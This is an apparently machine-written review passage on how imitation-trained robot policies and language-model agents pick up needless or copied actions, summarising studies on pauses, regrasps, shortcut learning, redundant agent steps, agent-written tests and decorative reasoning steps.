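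Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, question how serious the problem is. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories often did little harm if the network had a suitable architecture and enough data. In one task, a robot had to push a block to the center of a table and then return it to its starting side. Policies with a long history did badly when trained on 24 demonstrations but well when trained on 48. Another task, from Sobol Mark and colleagues, was to move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows. Sobol Mark and colleagues' policy with an ordinary history had succeeded in 25% of runs after training on 250 demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues achieved a high success rate with 100 demonstrations and without selecting frames, though on a different robot.

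They also concluded that the benefit of past-token prediction by itself is unclear. Their standard policies already predicted past actions, as the original Diffusion Policy did, and some still failed. When they removed this feature, performance suffered in two tasks with the usual amount of data but showed no clear pattern with half as much.

Torne and colleagues had also trained the part of the network that processes images on short histories, then frozen it, which they regarded as a way to save computation. Agarwal and colleagues found that this freezing accounted for some of the success, except in the block-pushing task. But freezing lowered the score from 56% to 44% in the code-entry task of Sobol Mark and colleagues, so its effect may depend on the task or the architecture. Agarwal and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of the smaller differences they found may be due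 to chance.

When their long-history policies failed with few demonstrations, it was usually because they handled the block poorly. Policies that pushed it to the center and back mostly returned it to the correct side, so they had not lost track of the past. This looks more like overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training examples that do not apply to new situations. Training on a mixture of short and long histories improved success by a factor of 1.25 to 2 when data were scarce. Both 2026 studies found that more data helps. There is good evidence of copying in older policies that predict a single action, but Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to Diffusion Policies.

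### Useless actions among these failures

Nearly all these experiments measure reliance on an irrelevant input through lost rewards and failed runs, which do not show whether any particular action was useless. In the most famous failure, a car keeps braking at a green light. It would get further if it stopped braking, so $\Delta$ is negative and the action is harmful rather than useless.

A few observations seem to show useless actions. In the marshmallow task, Sobol Mark and colleagues saw a policy with an ordinary history make the dropping movement with an empty gripper, or try to grasp again when it was already holding marshmallows. Their demonstrations included second attempts after failed grasps, where the movement had a purpose, so a second attempt after a successful grasp would be vestigial. Agarwal and colleagues saw one architecture grasp again unnecessarily in their version of the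 task, although its success rate was similar to that of the other architectures. Neither team counted these movements or tested what happened without them, and a second grasp could be harmful if it made the robot drop what it held.

Policies can also repeat useless actions because they have too little information. In a search for keys, policies that received only the current view repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer, because nothing in view showed that they had already looked there. Masking an irrelevant input would not have helped. When Sobol Mark and colleagues gave the policy the frames in which each drawer had first opened, it searched the drawers without rechecking any.

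## Robot policies compared with their demonstrators

To measure how much of a robot's wasted movement comes from its operators, researchers need to count the same movement in the recordings and in the rollouts. Guo and colleagues did this for pauses and regrasps, applying the same speed and contact rules to both sets of data. Their study is the most direct comparison of a habit in people and in the policies trained to imitate them.

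### Pauses and second grasps

Two experienced and two inexperienced operators each recorded 50 demonstrations of placing the square nut and 50 of moving the can. For the experienced pair and the inexperienced pair, the table lists each operator's figure, then the average for policies trained on the pair's recordings. The smaller training sets had 24 demonstrations for the nut and 26 for the can.

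| Measure | The two operators | Policies, smaller set | Policies, 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, experienced: time paused | 5% and 2% | 7% | 8% |
| Nut, inexperienced: time paused | 5% and 11% | 16% | 22% |
| Can, experienced: time paused | 0% and 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Can, inexperienced: time paused | 1% and 9% | 18% | 8% |
| Nut, experienced: runs with a regrasp | 2% and 2% | 12% | 9% |
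| Nut, inexperienced: runs with a regrasp | 20% and 18% | 25% | 27% |
| Can, experienced: runs with a regrasp | not recorded | 2% | 1% |
| Can, inexperienced: runs with a regrasp | not recorded | 8% | 7% |

Policies trained on demonstrations from the inexperienced pair of operators paused and regrasped more in every comparison, as expected if policies inherit these behaviors. The amounts matched less well in the nut task, where the experienced pair paused for 3.5% of the time on average and their policies for 8%, while the inexperienced pair averaged 8% and their policies 22%. The can policies matched their operators more closely once they were trained on 100 demonstrations.

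Policies trained on 50 nut demonstrations from each pair paused for 16% of the time and regrasped in 22% of runs. Averaging the two groups' policies equally would give 15% and 18%, and weighting them by their shares of the training sequences would give 17% and 21%. Either way, the mixed policies seem to have learned a blend of the two styles.

### Inherited or amplified?

The nut policies' measured pausing was more than double their operators', but the two counts cover different kinds of run. Every demonstration succeeded, and its count stopped at that point. The count for a failed policy run continued for 100 seconds, and a robot stalled above the rod can stand still for most of that time.

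Of the runs by policies trained on 100 inexperienced demonstrations, 52% succeeded. If the robot paused for 8% of the time in the successful runs, as the operators did, a rough calculation shows that it would have to pause for 37% of the time in failed runs to bring the average to 22%. The same calculation for the experienced operators and the policies trained on their demonstrations gives 14%. Neither figure is implausible, so the averages are compatible with the policies pausing no more than the operators in successful runs.

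Failed runs don't fully explain the pausing, though. In the nut task, policies trained on only 24 demonstrations from inexperienced operators succeeded in 10% of runs and paused for 16% of the time. With 100 demonstrations, they failed far less often but paused more. Perhaps a badly trained policy fails by wandering and a better one by getting stuck. In the can task, pausing fell from 18% to 8% as success rose from 30% to 78%. This fits the prediction that policies behave more like their operators as they get more training data, but the nut task result goes against it.

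A policy may also pause for reasons other than copying its operators' pauses. Where operators moved in different directions from similar positions, it may waver between those directions and hardly move. If it tends to repeat its previous action, as in the copycat problem, it will prolong any pause it begins. Guo and colleagues also ran the policies with most of the random variation in their actions switched off, which could leave a slow drift below the speed threshold, so that it was counted as a pause. Separating these explanations would require pause rates for successful runs alone and a check on whether policies pause at the same points in the task as their operators.

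For speed, Guo and colleagues compared only runs that succeeded with a single grasp, measuring the time from that grasp to success. In the nut demonstrations, the inexperienced operators took 1.74 times as long as the experienced ones. For the policies trained on those demonstrations, the ratio was 1.95. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly (1.57 to 1.91 for the operators and 1.84 to 2.06 for the policies), so the clones reproduced the difference in pace and exaggerated it modestly at most. Any slowness that all the clones shared would cancel out of this ratio. For the can policies the ratio was 1.88, but the can recordings lack the contact data needed to calculate the operators' ratio.

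Policies also inherited the styles of individual operators. Each policy in one comparison was trained on 40 nut demonstrations from a single operator. The policies trained on the two experienced operators had median success times of 7.6 and 11.2 seconds, compared with 14.1 and 16.8 seconds for the two operators of middling skill and 18.5 and 18.8 seconds for the two inexperienced ones.

Most of this slowness remains when the pauses are removed. The inexperienced operators' nut recordings were 1.93 times as long as the experienced operators', and still 1.81 times as long after every slow frame is cut from both sets. Guo and colleagues did not retrain policies on recordings without the pauses, so it is unknown how many of the pauses were useless. There is therefore good evidence that policies inherit their demonstrators' pace, suggestive evidence that they inherit pauses, and weak evidence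 of amplification.

### Reaching for a bottle that is gone

A clone can also repeat an entire movement after the reason for it has disappeared. The clearest examples come from *vision-language-action models*, robot policies built on a pretrained image-and-text model and trained on demonstrations. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks where many succeed more than 90% of the time. The test scenes have the same objects and instructions as the training scenes, and positions differ too little to notice.

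*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, three models from 2024 and 2025. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. The models had success rates above 90% on the standard benchmark, and the table shows how they did on this and other tasks after the changes.

| Change | What the policy did | Success after the change |
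|---|---|---|
| Target object moved | Reached toward its old position | 0% beyond 0.2 units of distance for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5 |
| Target object removed | Tried to grasp it where it usually stood | Impossible |
| Target replaced by alphabet soup | Grasped the soup | Impossible; the dressing was absent |
| Instruction replaced by a string such as "xxx" | Made nearly the same movement toward the dressing | Examples only, no rate |
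| Two learned tasks joined in one instruction | Replayed fragments of familiar movements | Failed consistently |

The models differed in rigidity. In one group of tasks with the objects in new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two models never succeeded.

The cases of the missing bottle and the meaningless instruction are individual examples, so they show that such behavior occurs but not how often. The response to gibberish may also be reasonable, since a person given a garbled note in front of a bottle and a basket might well put the bottle in the basket. A valid instruction for a different task is a harder test, and the models nearly always failed when the target or the required action changed, even though the new tasks used elements from the training data. The paper is inconsistent about reworded instructions, reporting severe sensitivity to paraphrase in one place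 and apparent stability in another.

The removal test reveals little about the empty grasp, even though the grasp looks like a pure case of useless action. With no bottle in the scene, the robot fails whether or not it closes its gripper, so $\Delta$ is zero for every action it could take. In the training scenes, the same grasp was essential. The fault is in how the policy uses its inputs, since it reaches for the usual spot whether or not the bottle is there. Ignoring a relevant input in this way is the reverse of relying on an irrelevant one, but the two often occur together because a policy that ignores the bottle must be relying on something else.

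### Copying the motion or the purpose

*The Imitator Game*, by Zhou and colleagues, measures how far a policy can depart from a demonstrated motion when the scene requires it. The policy receives a video of a person performing a task, or a detailed written description of the video, and then acts in its own scene. At the first of four levels, the robot's scene has the same objects in the same places as the video. The second level rearranges the objects, and the third replaces one with another of the same kind, such as loose tea for a tea bag. At the fourth level, the robot has to achieve the same purpose with a different kind of object, such as a faucet instead of a teapot.

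The researchers tested nine models in simulation and four of them on a real two-armed robot, where volunteers judged the recorded runs without knowing the model or the level. After pretraining on other tasks and then training on ten robot demonstrations of each new task, the four models had these success rates:

| Model | Same scene | Objects rearranged | Same kind of object | Different kind of object |
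|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues describe a collapse at the fourth level, but most of the drop comes from XSkill, which learns skills common to human and robot videos. Its success rate fell 27 percentage points between the third and fourth levels, while the average for the other three models fell from 33% to 29%. Each model was run 75 times at each level, so differences of a few points mean little. The drop is more convincing because it also occurred on tasks from the pretraining data, where average success fell from 54% to 39%.

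In simulation, success did not collapse at the fourth level. It averaged 62%, 57%, 48% and 63% on the pretraining tasks across the four levels. The researchers attribute the dip at the third level to the simulated tasks also switching which arm had to do the work, so the familiar motion no longer applied. At the fourth level, they say, the robot could often handle the simulated substitute with roughly the motion it had already learned. Success therefore seems to depend less on how far the purpose is from the demonstrated objects than on whether an old motion still works. This is strong evidence for motion copying, which explains both the drop on the real robot and its absence in simulation.

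Policies failed in similar ways on the real robot. When asked to return a remote control to its box, with a substitute container in place of the original, they often grasped the remote convincingly but then put it in the wrong place or let go too early. Children who overimitate are more flexible in their movements than the policies. For example, they chose an easier grip to turn the wire cage.

These policies relied at least partly on their instructions. Zhou and colleagues replaced the demonstration video with one of an unrelated task while leaving the simulated scene unchanged. Diffusion Policy's success at the original task fell from 67% to zero, so it depended heavily on the video. ACT's success fell from 81% to 30%, so in almost a third of runs it performed the scene's usual task even though the video showed a different one. When the video showed a similar but incorrect task, π0.5's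 success fell from 73% to 15%. Cloned policies therefore do not always ignore instructions as the one in the gibberish example did. Whether they do probably depends on which inputs the training data required them to use.

### How narrow, fragmented data teach a fixed motion

If all fifty demonstrations show the box in the same place, a policy can predict every reach without detecting the box, and the cloning loss does not penalize it for this. More data helps only if it breaks such regularities. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines why large robot datasets often fail to do so.

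Open X-Embodiment is a collection of more than a million robot episodes assembled from many smaller datasets. Each laboratory recorded in its own rooms, with its own cameras and a narrow set of tasks. The images within each dataset are much less varied than those in ordinary image collections, and different datasets hardly overlap. The background or camera angle can therefore indicate which laboratory made a recording and which tasks are likely.

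A small model makes this precise. Let $u$ stand for what should determine the action, such as the instruction, and $v$ for something irrelevant, such as the camera angle. Two equally large datasets share no values of $u$ and no values of $v$, and within each dataset the two vary independently. Seeing $v$ then reveals which dataset a recording came from, which is exactly one bit of information about $u$. Let $C$ be the sum of the entropies (the amounts of variety, in bits) of $u$ and $v$ within the two datasets. The total entropies over the combined data satisfy $H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2$, so the normalized correlation is

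$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2 \times 1}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

If one dataset always shows a box from the left and the other always shows a jar from the right, $C = 0$ and the correlation is 1. The policy can choose its task from the camera angle alone. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles in each dataset, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so their sum is $C = 8$ and the correlation falls to one third. The angle still gives one bit of information about the object, because a left-hand view rules out every object in the other dataset. Only overlap between the datasets can remove this shortcut.

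Xing and colleagues found such shortcuts in practice. They told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the collection's datasets. All three instead tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different dataset. The researchers then trained π0 on a real robot, using demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one angle and demonstrations of a second instruction filmed from another. When the robot received the second instruction but saw the scene from the first angle, it carried out the first instruction. It succeeded in 20% of runs with the instructions and angles swapped in this way.

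Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both angles, raised success to 75%. People rated how far the policy followed the shortcut, and their score fell from 0.6 to zero. Some of the gain may have come from having more demonstrations, but artificially generating each dataset's images from the other's angle, with no new demonstrations, also raised success, to 55%. Overlap in camera angles therefore seems to help by itself.

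More variety in the training data can also make a policy perform worse. In a simulated experiment, researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, fell to zero on new combinations of task and angle because the angle now identified the exact task.

This theory accounts well for policies that follow the scene instead of the instruction. It fits the memorized reaching in LIBERO less directly, because a policy can't learn a correlation from an object that never moves. In both cases, the policy could reproduce the recordings without using the input that matters, and this can happen even if the demonstrator made no useless movements.

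### Remedies for memorized motions

One remedy is to hide part of the policy's input during training. In *MaskVLA*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA adapted for two arms and three cameras. They found that it concentrated on details in the overhead view, such as logos on the robot's arm and the edges of the table, and largely ignored the wrist cameras. Their method blacks out the overhead image at random in about a tenth of training steps, so the policy has to learn from the wrist cameras as well. All the cameras work normally when the robot acts.

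With masking, average success in four simulated tasks rose from 63% to 80%. In scenes with random lighting, backgrounds and clutter, it rose from 55% to 75%. Three quarters of that second gain came from one task, stacking three bowls, where success rose from 6% to 66%; the other three tasks gained about seven points on average. The 75% appears to combine the better of two masking rates for each task, though a fixed rate of 10% gives almost the same result, 74%. Masking 20% of the time lowered success to 50%, below the unmasked policy. The method can help when one camera dominates, but it needs careful tuning.

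Jiang and colleagues measured success but did not count empty grasps or needless movements. Masking, like hiding the dashboard from the driving policy, can correct reliance on the wrong input. But it leaves the demonstrated actions unchanged, so it does not train the policy to drop habits copied from the demonstrator.

Sagheb and Losey's counterfactual cloning method changes the actions instead: during training, it can replace each recorded action with any other within a chosen radius. A larger radius produces a simpler policy that may depart further from what the teacher did. In an air hockey experiment, the robot learned to hit the puck consistently from demonstrations in which the teacher sometimes missed it. Sagheb and Losey report that the method generally outperformed earlier ways of learning from fixed recordings, across several kinds of artificial noise and with data from 20 human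 teachers.

Those gains concern errors that spoil the task, and it is uncertain whether they extend to useless actions. Suppose an operator stops at random moments while moving the hand at 10 centimeters per second. The radius must be at least 10 centimeters per second to replace a stop with the usual movement. A smaller radius leaves some of the pause in place, but one that large also allows training to change many correct movements. A stop that always comes at the same point would probably remain at any radius, like the regular tap on the lid.

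A third approach is to judge demonstrations by what happens when a robot copies them. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) train a policy on all the recordings and run it; fewer than 100 runs can be enough. They then train a small network to distinguish the robot's positions in successful runs from those in failed ones, discard the demonstrations that look more like failures, and train the policy again. This can filter out a technique that works for a person but not for the robot, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. Success rates were 15 to 35 percentage points higher than those of policies trained on all the demonstrations.

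Such a filter might remove some recordings with long waits if those waits cause the policy to stall. It would have helped little with Cowling's data, because every demonstration began with an idle period. It would also keep recordings that include a tap on the lid, because a robot that copies the tap opens the box just as reliably.

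## Needless steps taken by language models

A language model that acts by typing commands leaves a complete written record, so its needless actions are easier to identify than a robot's pauses. Some of the most detailed counts of these actions come from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands such as "open drawer 3" and reads what it finds.

### Redundant actions in household plans

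Ding and colleagues, who call an action redundant only if the agent already knew enough to see that it was pointless, sort such actions into five categories:

| Category | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Re-observation | Gathers facts it has already seen | Rereads the contents of a shelf |
| Unnecessary search | Keeps exploring after finding the target | Opens more cabinets after seeing the mug |
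| Unnecessary manipulation | Changes something irrelevant or undoes progress | Takes the mug back off the shelf where it belongs |
| Failed retry | Repeats a failed attempt without fixing the cause | Tries again to put down a cup it isn't holding |
| Repeated operation | Redoes something that is still done | Reheats a hot potato |

The category of a needless step can depend on what the agent knows. While an agent is still looking for a mug, returning to a cabinet it found empty is a re-observation. Once it has seen the mug elsewhere, opening a new cabinet is an unnecessary search.

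In one episode, the agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. By step 8 it had seen the lamp on a dresser and found two drawers empty. Applying the definition to the remaining steps gives the verdicts in the last column:

| Step | Action | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Go to drawer 3 | It is closed | Prepares step 9 |
| 9 | Open drawer 3 | A credit card | Reasonable search |
| 10 | Go to drawer 4 | Nothing | Reasonable search |
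| 11 | Look | Drawers 4 and 5, with nothing beside them | Probably a re-observation |
| 12 | Go to desk 1 | Three bowls, among other things | Finds the target |
| 13 | Take bowl 3 | The agent holds the bowl | Needed |
| 14 | Go to dresser 1 | The lamp | Needed |
| 15 | Use the desk lamp | The lamp is on | Completes the task |

Step 11 is a borderline case. The agent had just read that drawer 4 was empty, so it was unlikely to learn much by looking around from the same spot. Someone who knew where the bowls were could delete step 11 and everything before it, because the last four actions complete the task by themselves. But the definition counts at most one of steps 8 to 11 as redundant.

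Ding and colleagues compared three agents in this household, in ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and in Crafter (a survival game). Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had no training on the tasks. PABU had such training and carried a written summary of its progress from step to step. LAMB, their own agent, learned partly by imitating expert actions and stored its memory as lists of numbers instead of text. The table shows the share of all actions that were redundant:

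| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained on the tasks | over 49% | 35.6% | about 34% or more |
| PABU | 34.1% | 4.7% | 17.0% |
| LAMB | 16.4% | 9.5% | 0.9% |

In ALFWorld, failed retries made up 20.1% of PABU's actions. LAMB had no failed retries, unnecessary manipulations or repeated operations, so all of its redundancy came from re-observation and unnecessary search. Excluding failed retries, LAMB's redundancy rate was about two percentage points higher than PABU's.

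Forgetting probably explains much of PABU's wasted steps. Ding and colleagues suggest that a written summary tends to record that the agent tried something but not whether it worked. They tested this by asking a language model to use PABU's summary to pick out an earlier observation from four candidates. Eight steps after the observation, it chose correctly 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With LAMB's memory, the choice was correct every time. The test used only 24 cases, but the failure resembles that of the robots that kept reopening the same drawer.

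An agent with a lower redundancy rate than another can still complete fewer tasks or take more steps. In ScienceWorld, a smaller share of PABU's actions were redundant than LAMB's, but PABU completed only 61.5% of tasks, compared with LAMB's 83.5%. Ding and colleagues attribute PABU's lower redundancy rate to its stopping early on long tasks, before redundant actions would normally accumulate. In ALFWorld, LAMB had the lower redundancy rate but averaged 13.9 steps per run, compared with PABU's 13.2. If these averages describe the same runs as the redundancy rates, LAMB took about 2.3 redundant actions per task and PABU about 4.5, but LAMB also took about three more actions that were not redundant.

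### Redundant text is a different problem

An agent can process needless text even when it takes no needless actions. In most agent systems, the model rereads the whole record of earlier commands and results before each new command. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied this record in coding agents, which repair software by reading files, editing them and running programs. The average record for one repair held 48,400 tokens (word fragments) after 40 steps. Because the model reread the growing record at every step, it processed about a million tokens in total.

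An inspection of 100 records of coding agents' work found three kinds of waste. Some text was useless from the start, such as lists of cache files. Some repeated what the record already contained, as when an editing command included the old code and the tool then printed the new code back. The rest was no longer needed, such as the contents of files that the agent had opened while looking for the faulty one. In one case, running a set of tests was useful, but 1,714 of the 1,995 tokens of output listed the individual tests instead of describing the one failure.

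Their remedy, AgentDiet, has a cheaper model shorten long entries two steps after they appear. It cut the text that the main model read by 40% to 60%, with these effects on its work:

| Main model and benchmark | Solved, before and after | Average steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Python repairs | 64.5%, 66.5% | 39.6, 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python repairs | 50.5%, 52.0% | 38.0, 37.4 |
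| Claude 4 Sonnet, seven other languages | 40.0%, 39.0% | 70.4, 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, seven other languages | 21.7%, 22.7% | 57.2, 43.9 |

In three of the four comparisons, the agents took almost as many steps as they did before the text was deleted. The deleted text was therefore mostly redundant, but this does not show whether the steps were redundant too. In the fourth comparison, the number of steps fell by 23% with no drop in success, so a cluttered record may sometimes cause needless actions.

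Deleting too much has the opposite effect. In a smaller trial on 100 repairs, Xiao and colleagues erased every long entry after the two-step delay. The average number of steps rose from 39.7 to 45.4, presumably because the agent had to look things up again, and the share of repairs solved fell from 65% to 58%. These lookups would not be redundant under Ding and colleagues' definition, because the agent no longer had the information.

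### Tests that coding agents write for themselves

Coding agents often write a small test program before finishing a repair. This looks like good practice, but it could also be a habit that contributes little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analyzed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. A run succeeds if the repaired program passes the benchmark's own tests, which are separate from any the agent writes. With the standard prompt, six models from late 2025 had these results:

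| Model | Tasks in which it wrote test files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 ranked near the top and almost never wrote a test file. But these models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show what the tests contributed. Comparing runs of the same model is not much more informative. Agents ran their new tests an average of 6.5 times on tasks they failed and 4.8 times on tasks they solved, probably because harder faults need more testing.

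Chen and colleagues therefore changed the prompt. They asked two models to write at least one new test file and told two others not to write any new test files or scripts. The models started or stopped writing test files as requested on 37% to 93% of tasks:

| Model and instruction | Tasks with the intended change | Solved, before and after | 95% interval for the change in success | Change in text read |
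|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write none | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write none | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points | −32.9% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as much text and solved only 13 fewer of the 500 tasks, which is good evidence that its test files and scripts added a lot of reading for what they achieved.

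The results don't prove that the tests were useless ($\Delta = 0$). The interval for Kimi K2 Thinking includes a loss of 6.4 percentage points, or 32 tasks. Both models that stopped writing tests also solved fewer tasks. In the 373 tasks where DeepSeek's model actually stopped, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28. The test files may therefore have helped, but this comparison could be misleading because it covers only tasks selected by what the model did in each run.

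An unchanged total can also hide opposite effects. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks under each prompt, but it solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. The tests could have helped with some faults and misled the model on others. These changes could equally be due to chance, since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same prompt. Chen and colleagues ran each condition once per task, which is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

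The instruction also may not have stopped GPT-5.2 from testing its repairs. An agent can run the project's existing tests or type a short check directly into the command line without creating a test file, and the study counted neither as writing a test. Some baseline runs also used a different version of the agent software or reached the model through a different provider, so the prompt was not the only difference.

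Conventional tests contain *assertions*, statements that raise an error if a result is wrong, but many of the files mainly printed values for the model to read. In the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its files averaged 5 assertions and 20 print commands. All five models that wrote enough files to analyze printed more than they asserted, and most of the printed values were results or intermediate values. Such a file can show the agent how an unfamiliar program behaves, so it would not be redundant under the household definition even if it never caught an error.

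A more direct check is to break the program and see whether a test fails. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to grade agents that have been asked to write tests. The tests should pass on working code, then fail when the relevant part is replaced with a stub that does nothing. A test that passes both times can't detect even this crude fault. Applying the same check to files that agents write unprompted would show which of them could have caught a bad repair, though it wouldn't measure the value of the printed results.

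### Measuring the effect of a reasoning step

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether each sentence of that reasoning affects the answer. Its measure, the True-Thinking Score, resembles removing an action and checking whether the agent still succeeds, but it tracks the model's confidence in its final answer instead of its success.

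One method scores a step $s$ by stopping the reasoning right after it, adding the words "The final result is" and reading off the probability of $y^*$, the answer the model gave after its full reasoning. It then repeats the measurement after adding a random nonzero integer between −3 and 3 to the numbers in the step, or after deleting the step if it contains no numbers. The difference between the two probabilities shows how much the model was relying on the step.

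They make this comparison twice. The first time, the earlier reasoning $C$ is intact, which shows whether the answer needs the step when everything else is right. The second time, they also change the numbers in all the earlier steps, giving $C'$. This shows whether the step can support the answer when the rest of the reasoning points elsewhere. With $s'$ for the changed step, the score is

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big| + \big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big).$$

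Suppose a model calculates the price of three books at \$12 each with \$5 off. It writes that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31, then checks that 31 + 5 = 36. With the earlier lines intact, its probability of answering 31 might be 0.99 after the correct check and 0.97 after a changed one. With the earlier lines changed, the probabilities might be 0.40 and 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The check serves its purpose because it helps considerably when the earlier work is wrong, even though it hardly matters when that work is right.

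One real check did neither. Nemotron3-Nano, an open-weight model, simplified

$$\frac{\sec x}{\sin x} - \frac{\sin x}{\cos x}$$

to $\cot x$, then worked through the algebra again under the heading "Check". Zhao and colleagues changed a 1 in the check to a 4 and altered several exponents. The probability of $\cot x$ moved by $6.4 \times 10^{-12}$ with the earlier work intact and by $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ with it changed, for a score of about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. The model had written a check without using it.

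Zhao and colleagues call steps with little effect "decorative", which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this definition, as were about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations. For one 7-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

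These shares probably overstate how much reasoning is useless. The score is based on the model's answer immediately after each step, so it can miss a step that matters only later. If a solution begins by calling an unknown length $x$, the model may be unable to answer at that point with or without the definition. The step would then score near zero even if every later line depended on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. When two sentences contain the same number, the score can also understate the effect of each, because the model can get the number from the other. Changing all the earlier steps reduces this problem but does not remove it. Zhao and colleagues call the score approximate and say that it can miss some causal paths.

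### Taking the low-scoring steps out

Removing many steps at once is a stronger test because it also detects steps that can replace one another. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps that Nemotron3-Super-120B had written, deleted some and asked the model to answer from the rest. Deleting the lowest-ranked half preserved most of the model's accuracy, while deleting the highest-ranked steps quickly reduced it. The ranking therefore identifies text that the model doesn't need when answering from a finished solution. But the model wrote the remaining steps with the deleted ones in its context, and it might not have reached them otherwise.

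Training on the shortened solutions comes closer to answering that. Zhao and colleagues took 300 solutions to MATH problems, removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B to imitate the result. They compared it with the original model and with two other ways of training a model to write less:

| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
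|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| Solutions shortened by a text-compression model | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| The model's own concise solutions | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Solutions without the low-scoring steps | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

Zhao and colleagues report a 66% reduction in length on MATH, but the length fell from 732 to 488 tokens, which is a reduction of one third. The 66% seems to be the share that remained. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems not used in training, the reasoning became 20% shorter and accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, which suggests that the training did more than remove useless text. Comparing this model with one trained on the same solutions at full length would show how much of the change came from the shortening.

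A step that the model ignores may still contain something useful. Zhao and colleagues looked at cases where earlier reasoning was wrong and a later check was right, but the model still gave the wrong answer. They shifted the network's internal activity during the check toward the pattern typical of high-scoring steps, which corrected at best about 51% of the answers.

### Copying from the prompt

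A language model can also pick up a needless step without further training. The prompt contains the model's earlier actions, which are much like a set of worked examples, and the model may continue the pattern.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether language models avoid repeating a command after seeing it fail. The experiments used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on simulated software tools and short programming problems. Each test took a correct command and introduced a typical mistake, such as a missing argument. Gumaan then compared the model's probability of writing the faulty command before and after the record showed that it had failed. The probability rose for every model, with the odds of each token in the command increasing by a factor of about 2.8. When there were four possible commands, the probability of choosing the failed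 one rose from 6% to 54%.

The rise could come from seeing the command in the record or from misreading the error. Let $a$ be the failed command, $C$ the prompt before it, $o$ the error message and $o_0$ a neutral reply that reports neither success nor failure. The total change splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,o)}{\pi(a\mid C)} = \log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,o_0)}{\pi(a\mid C)} + \log\frac{\pi(a\mid C,a,o)}{\pi(a\mid C,a,o_0)}.$$

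The first term on the right measures the effect of having the command in the prompt, and the second measures the added effect of the error message. Gumaan found that the command's presence accounted for 83% of the rise. The error message made repetition slightly more likely for the software tools, where the message named the faulty argument again, and slightly less likely for the programming problems.

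This is a language-model version of the copycat problem, and the split isolates the influence of the previous action more cleanly than most of the robot experiments. It also predicts which remedies work. Replacing the failed command with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the command did not help. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model was given the same prompt that had produced the mistake and made it again.

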